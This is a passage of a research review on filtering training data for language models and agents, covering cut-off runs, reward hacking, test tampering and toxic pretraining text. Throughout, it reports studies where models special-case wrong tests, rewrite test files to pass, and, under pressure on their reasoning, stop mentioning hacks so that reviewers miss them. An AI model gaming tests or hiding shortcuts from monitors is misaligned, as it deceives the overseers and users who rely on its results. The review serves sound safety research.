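Together AI gives two reasons for this filtering. The first is that an agent may pass the tests without knowing it. It might fix the fault within ten steps and then edit random files until it hits the limit. Rewarding the whole run would reinforce the random edits, and training could collapse as such habits built up. The second is that the agent has a reason to test its work if only a deliberate submission can earn a reward. In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, filtering prevented or delayed the collapse.

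The second reason is that the agent came to think less at each step and take more steps. The evidence is from one run with filtering on, so the change might have happened without filtering.

The first reason is a good argument against rewarding unfinished runs, but not for leaving them out instead of scoring them all as zero. A score of zero would also withhold the reward, and it would give the agent an incentive to submit.

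*SWE-Master* found the opposite with a different agent, which had first learned from about 60,000 examples of successful work by stronger models and could take up to 150 turns. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of its runs hit a limit and scored zero. The agent tended to keep writing and revising tests instead of submitting. When Song and colleagues tested the code from these unfinished runs, 24.3% had already solved the task, so roughly one run in twenty overall scored zero despite having working code. The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed.

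Leaving out the unfinished runs, as DeepSWE had done, also led to a collapse. Song and colleagues instead submitted the code for the agent when it hit a limit, and gave half the usual reward if the code passed. They also told the agent after each turn how many steps it had left, much as Pardo and colleagues recommend when the limit is part of the task. Rewards then grew steadily. Over the whole reinforcement-learning stage, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, rose from 57.8% to 61.4%.

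Giving half a reward for working code that was never submitted has different effects on easy and hard problems. Suppose one of the two cut-off attempts in the earlier example contains working code. The group average becomes 3.5/8 ≈ 0.44, so that attempt gets credit of +0.06, compared with +0.56 for a submitted success. If the model usually solved the problem, the average would be above 0.5 and the same attempt would get negative credit. The model therefore learns to submit sooner on problems it can usually solve, and can still get a little credit for slow work on the others.

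Song and colleagues think their result differs from DeepSWE's because their agent had already learned from long demonstrations and their tasks were harder. That is plausible, but they didn't vary these factors separately. They still left out one kind of failed run, in which faulty hardware prevented the software environment from starting. This is much safer than leaving out long runs, because the fault had nothing to do with the agent's behaviour.

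*SWE-MILE* (2026) uses a different compromise, which also gives partial reward to a run that hits a limit but passes the tests. The reward is the step at which the code reached its target divided by the total number of steps. An agent that fixed the fault at step 6 of 60 and then kept working needlessly until the limit would get 0.1, which addresses Together AI's concern. But an agent that found the fix at step 54 would get 0.9, so among runs that hit the limit, a later fix earns more.

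*Long-MDR* (2026) trains a research agent with penalties for idling, looping and hitting the limit, but applies them only if the final answer falls short, so a slow run that succeeds isn't penalized. Rewards can't fall below zero, so the penalties also have no effect on an unsuccessful run that earned no partial credit.

### Models that learn not to finish

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against excluding cut-off attempts entirely. It uses *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the final score from what the model has written so far. This prediction replaces the group average. Because PPO trains two networks, engineers can exclude cut-off attempts from the model's training, the critic's training, or both.

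Zhou and colleagues compared these options on open-ended programming problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. When they left cut-off attempts out of training for both the model and the critic, the average score of finished attempts rose, but the share of attempts that hit the limit approached 100% and the overall score stayed low. The best version left cut-off attempts out of the model's training but kept them in the critic's.

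They show mathematically why leaving the cut-off attempts out of both fails. With an accurate critic, training then maximises the average score among attempts that finish, however few those are. Suppose one model finishes 90% of its attempts and gets half of those right, for an overall success rate of 45%. Another finishes only 10% and gets 80% of those right, so it scores higher on this objective despite an overall success rate of 8%.

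If the critic still learns from the cut-off attempts, it predicts a lower score, so finished attempts get more credit. The last row of the eight-attempt table shows the same effect. The model never trains on the two cut-off attempts, but they bring the average down to 0.375, so the finished attempts again have a total credit of +0.75.

This treatment was not reliably better on its own. The table gives the best validation scores from single training runs. The full EasyPPO method adds two changes that limit the influence of problems with erratic scores.

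| Task | No filtering | Left out of the model's training only | Full EasyPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended programming | 12.9 | 13.9 | 14.8 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics | 64.1 | 60.7 | 65.5 |
| Answering questions with repeated searches | 39.5 | 41.7 | 43.2 |

On mathematics, filtering alone did worse than no filtering. On programming, two of three runs with filtering alone collapsed, while none of the three with the full method did. Zhou and colleagues therefore make a strong case for training the critic on cut-off attempts, but a weaker case for excluding those attempts from the model's training.

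A more selective approach is to leave out only the cut-off attempts that look sound. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, trained small models to write programs. When they left out every attempt that hit the limit, performance rose quickly and then declined. The more attempts they left out, the faster the answers lengthened and the less varied they became.

Their alternative leaves out a random share of the attempts that hit the limit, and only those that have not produced a wrong answer and whose last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them. The rest still count, so a model that repeats itself until it hits the limit gets a bad score. This gave more stable training and better final results than leaving out all cut-off attempts or none.

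Taken literally, though, the repetition test catches a loop only if the length of the repeated passage divides evenly into 128 tokens. It would miss a model that repeated the same 100-token paragraph, or an agent like the one in *SWE-Master* if it kept rewriting its tests in slightly different words.

Filtering also changes how much of the training data comes from each problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts each at an easy problem and a hard one, and finishes all the easy attempts but only two of the hard ones. Removing the cut-off attempts reduces the hard problem's share from 8 of 16 attempts to 2 of 10.

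If one of the two finished attempts at the hard problem is right, that attempt gets a credit of 0.5 when the average leaves out the cut-off attempts and 0.875 when it counts them as failures. If both are right and the cut-offs are left out, the model appears to have solved the problem every time, so neither attempt gets any credit. An algorithm such as DAPO, which replaces problems the model always solves, might then discard this one as too easy, even though the model failed to finish six of its eight attempts.

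## Language models trained after bad transcripts are removed

Engineers leave unfinished attempts out of training because they don't know how those attempts would have ended. They also leave out finished attempts that ended badly. For *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, they often collect transcripts, delete those that show failure or misconduct, and train on the rest.

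Some of the pessimistic offline learners described earlier benefited from this kind of deletion because they avoid whatever isn't in the data. Ordinary fine-tuning instead makes a language model more likely to write the text that remains, and a transcript that ends well can still contain text that nobody meant to teach.

### Gaming tests after training on honest answers

*Reward hacking* means getting a good mark by exploiting the way a task is marked instead of doing the task. People usually explain it by saying that some gamed answers got good marks in training. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to produce it without rewarding any gamed answers.

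They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple programming problems along with the tests its code had to pass. One test in each problem was wrong. In one problem, for example, the code had to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test required the answer 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. Correct code fails such a test, so the model can pass it only by *special-casing*, which here means writing code that returns 20 for exactly those inputs.

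The experiment had three steps:

1. The model answered the problems under an instruction to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It gamed at least one test in 28% of its answers.
2. The researchers removed the gamed answers. They drew ten answers per problem, picked one that another language model had judged honest, and then checked the data by hand. This left 146 answers, each with the model's written reasoning followed by its code.
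3. They fine-tuned the model on these answers without the instruction, as if it had written them in response to an ordinary request.

After training on honest answers without the instruction, the model gamed the tests significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the instruction with the honest answers, the model gamed the tests less often than the original.

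They also trained models on gamed answers only. Training on gamed answers without the instruction had the strongest effect. Training on honest answers without the instruction led to nearly as much gaming as training on gamed answers with the instruction. A commenter on the post called that comparison misleading. A model that always sees the instruction next to a gamed answer can learn to game tests only when told to. The comparison with the original model is more informative.

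The labels were perfect only in that no answer special-cased a test. One of the ten randomly chosen answers in the post is wrong. Its code should count the swaps needed to sort a list of 0s and 1s, but it returns 1 for [0, 1], which is already sorted.

### Why honest answers carried the habit

Azarbal and colleagues think the model learned the tendency from the remaining reasoning. Half of the reasoning mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was incorrect. In one example, the model had to find the largest of three numbers. It planned to return the first number in some cases to satisfy a wrong test, but then wrote correct code. With the instruction gone, nothing in the prompt explains this focus on the tests, so the model learns to focus on them in any programming problem.

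The effect is unlikely to come from gamed answers that the judge missed, although that would be a simpler explanation. The researchers found two or three such answers and removed them, and the dataset was small enough for them to check much of it by hand. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked either an honest program or a special-cased one, so no judge was needed.

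The cause could also be *subliminal learning*, in which text written by one model passes a trait to another through patterns that have no visible connection to the trait. This is thought to work mainly between copies of the same model, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Gaming increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates. In every model, training without the instruction led to more gaming than training with it. Subliminal learning can't explain all of this, but it may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

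Another reader suggested that the filter had changed the mix of problems. If it removed the problems that are easy to game, the remaining data would mostly show the model talking about gaming on problems that are hard to game. Drawing ten answers per problem makes this less likely. Even if the model gamed a problem 90% of the time, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of the ten answers was honest, so most such problems would stay in the data.

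The most useful missing experiment is to train on the code without the reasoning. If the authors are right, most of the effect should disappear. They agree this test would be valuable.

The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could differ because the training taught the models both to consider gaming and to decide against it. The invented figures below show how the same training could raise one model's rate of gaming and lower another's.

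| Model | Considers gaming | Games the test after considering it | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely considers gaming, before training | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Same model, after training | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Usually considers gaming, before training | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Same model, after training | 90% | 40% | 36% |

Azarbal and colleagues say that their procedure is almost certainly not why leading models game tests today, and they confirmed the effect only on this programming task and its multiple-choice version. But engineers sometimes generate answers under a helpful instruction and then train without it, so that the model behaves as if the instruction were always there. OpenAI also reports on its alignment blog that training versions of several leading models reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward, without special prompting. That makes the concern more realistic,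 but it doesn't replicate the experiment.

### Cheating that passes the filter

Most filters are much cruder than checking 146 answers by hand. A common rule is to keep every transcript whose code passes the tests, which also keeps successful cheats. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of this rule in an arithmetic game where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can cheat by editing either.

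The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of these (fewer than 200), o4-mini had cheated by tampering with the test when it couldn't find an answer. They fine-tuned smaller models on this data and then trained them by reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing the test.

Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After the fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had previously stayed honest, cheated in over 96% of cases in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1-8B stayed honest throughout.

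The way the models cheated also suggests that they learned it from the fine-tuning data. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test file, whereas a smaller model that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone changed the target number. The amount of cheating in the data also mattered. When trained on datasets of 2,000 examples, Qwen2.5-3B went on to cheat about 19% of the time if 5% of the examples were cheats, and roughly half the time if 10% or 20% were.

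A filter that keeps only passing runs can raise the proportion of cheats. If a hard set of problems produces 60 honest solutions, 30 honest failures and 10 cheats that pass, the filter removes the honest failures and the share of cheats rises from 10% to 14%. Those failures may be the best examples of honesty in the set, because the model didn't cheat even when it couldn't solve the problem.

Passing runs can also be poor examples without any cheating. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites earlier work which found that many passing runs are "Lucky Passes", reached by brittle trial and error. It also cites an analysis of 9,374 runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção. Longer runs fail more often, but that relationship reverses once the analysis accounts for how difficult the tasks are. An engineer who deletes failed runs, or long ones, may therefore mostly be deleting hard tasks.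 (Cut-off attempts cause a similar problem in reinforcement learning.)

### Agents that also learn from failed runs

Success filters also throw away a lot of data. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, notes that GPT-4o succeeds on only 14% to 20% of WebArena's website tasks, so a success filter would remove at least 80% of its runs.

*AgentHER* recovers some removed transcripts by changing the goal. If an agent is asked to book a Friday flight but books a Saturday one, its transcript can be relabelled as an example of booking a Saturday flight. One language model writes the new goal and a second checks it. Human raters judged 97.1% of the relabelled WebArena runs correct, and relabelling 3,000 runs cost $2.98. The method recovers examples of how to use websites, but the new label omits the agent's mistake about the day, so the training data still contain only successes.

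*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that keeps information about failures. After each run a language model writes a short lesson, and the agent later receives relevant lessons in its prompt. On Gaia2, a set of tests for agents, lessons from failures gave the highest overall score, 58.9%. They did best on search tasks, with a gain of 14.3% over an agent without lessons, because they ruled out strategies that didn't work. On tasks that required carrying out a series of actions, lessons from successes were better, with a gain of 9.0%, because the agent benefited more from seeing the procedure done.

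In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), a model that had learned to use retrieved examples could improve on its own failed first attempts, although this seemed to depend on how varied its training cases were.

Both studies put the failures in the prompt, where the agent can treat them as warnings. If failed transcripts were added to fine-tuning data instead, the model would learn to imitate them. The robot navigation study similarly distinguished imitating failures from using them only to estimate the value of actions. The results for language-model agents therefore support keeping failures and labeling them, but they don't show that fine-tuning on successes and failures would beat fine-tuning on successes alone.

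### Toxic text in pretraining

*Pretraining* is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a large collection. Developers often remove toxic text, such as slurs and harassment, before pretraining. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this filtering makes toxicity harder to remove from the model later.

The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs for each. They then applied several methods for reducing toxicity.

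*Steering* changes the model's internal activations while it writes. Researchers use labelled text to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to toxicity, then push the activations the other way. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model on Toxigen, a set of prompts about demographic groups. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a higher prediction loss means the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text.

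| Method | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The toxic data made the untreated model worse but improved every treated model. In the most convincing comparison, the 10% model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering and lost much less of its general ability. The low score of 2.6 is less impressive because it came with the largest loss of general ability in the table.

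Results were more modest on a second test set, Real Toxicity Prompts. Medium steering reduced the 10% model's toxicity to 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering reduced the clean model's to 13.3 at a loss of 2.88. The toxic data gave no clear advantage in this comparison. Under strong steering, 38.5% of 200 deliberate attacks succeeded against the 10% model, compared with 46% against the clean model, but a gap of that size could be due to chance.

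Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to how models store concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap. They measure a concept's *entanglement* by how closely its direction aligns with its nearest neighbor's. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare pattern became much less entangled as its share of the data grew. If toxicity is rare in pretraining, its direction probably overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so steering away from it damages them too. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the activations of a model trained with 25% toxic data than from those of the model trained on clean data.

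When toxic data made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. The 10% figure applies to one small model, and the researchers say developers would have to find the right proportion for their own models.

The model also had to be trained on toxic text and then separately trained or steered against producing it. A developer who kept the toxic text but skipped the second step would get the worst model in the table.

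### When removing harmful data makes models safer

The evidence favours deletion when the data contains dangerous knowledge. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to undo its safety training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models whose pretraining data had been filtered were more than ten times as resistant to this retraining as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also calls filtering the safer option, because safeguards added later are still weak.

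This is compatible with the toxicity result because the goals differ. A model that doesn't know how to make a weapon can't explain how to make one, which is what the developer wants, but a model that can't recognise an insult may still produce one.

Misaligned behaviour seems closer to the toxicity case. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data improved alignment more than only removing discussion of misaligned AI. The paper suggests that the filtered model had seen little about AI behaviour in high-stakes situations and so had probably learned little about what could go wrong. It acknowledges that developers may still need to remove especially harmful examples.

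The case for filtering out bad behaviour is stronger for fine-tuning data. Besides the results from *Countdown-Code*, *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after a model learned to game tasks where this did minor harm, it gamed tasks where the harm was serious 78% of the time, up from 28%. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, which probably helped the habit spread. Even so, leaving supposedly harmless cheating in a dataset looks risky.

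*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested a filter on UltraChat, a widely used set of conversations for fine-tuning. A forecasting program predicted which examples would cause misalignment, and the researchers removed them. On a multiple-choice test with four models, training on the filtered data added less misalignment than the other options, except on one model, where it tied with a simpler classifier. With GPT-4.1 on Petri, an automated auditing tool, the filtered data raised the misalignment score by 0.09, compared with 0.13 for the full data and 0.12 for data filtered with the classifier.

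That advantage of 0.04 is small compared with another difference in the same test. Removing half the data at random raised the score by 0.21, which is 0.08 more than the full data did. Either random deletion does harm or the scores vary a lot between runs, and if they vary that much, a gain of 0.04 is weak evidence. The multiple-choice results are more convincing because they were consistent across models.

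### Penalising the shortcuts a reviewer can see

Engineers can keep a bad transcript and give it a low score instead of deleting it. As with cut-off attempts, a deleted answer gets no positive or negative credit, but an answer scored zero gets negative credit whenever other attempts at the problem succeed, which makes the model less likely to repeat it.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a full-scale training run that used this approach. An automated grader set the reward of confirmed cheats to zero before the algorithm compared the attempts. Confirmed cheats stayed below 2% of all attempts throughout training for both versions of the model. The engineers had already removed loopholes from the tasks, so the low rate isn't due to the scoring alone. The rate includes only cheats that the grader or the auditors recognised.

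Unrecognised reward hacking can be the larger problem. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studied tasks with some kinds of reward hacking that a classifier could detect and others that it couldn't. When the researchers penalised the detectable kinds, the models came to use the undetectable kinds at a high rate.

Google observed a related change in a training run where the model's written reasoning could affect its reward. In such a run, a model can raise its reward by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

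*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of its hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would then have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell from about 89 to 80. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen fewer hacks, even though the total had risen.

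In a comparison run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the silence. The comparison doesn't show that the pressure caused the extra hacking, since hacking can increase during reinforcement learning anyway. The run was also small and not part of any production model.

Deleting transcripts would not have put the same direct pressure on the reasoning. But if engineers had deleted every transcript in which the model mentioned a hack, the only hacks left in the data would have been ones it did not mention. Azarbal and colleagues had the opposite problem, because they selected transcripts by their answers and the tendency remained in the reasoning. A filter that checks both the reasoning and the answer would catch more hacks, but it would still miss any that appear in neither.

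It is uncertain how much this matters for real deployment logs. Khalifa and colleagues could count every cheat because they had an exact way to check each answer, and Azarbal and colleagues knew that every problem contained a wrong test. A company that reviews its users' conversations usually has neither advantage. Users may also leave before they notice a shortcut, so their complaints are a poor substitute for checking the answers.

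The company could estimate what its reviewers miss by checking a random sample of conversations without relying on the transcripts, for example by running hidden tests on the code. If reviewers flag 20 of 1,000 conversations and the tests confirm those and find another 30, the reviewers caught 40% of the known cheats. Without such a sample, the company can't tell whether a clean log means that the model behaves well or that its misconduct is hard to see.
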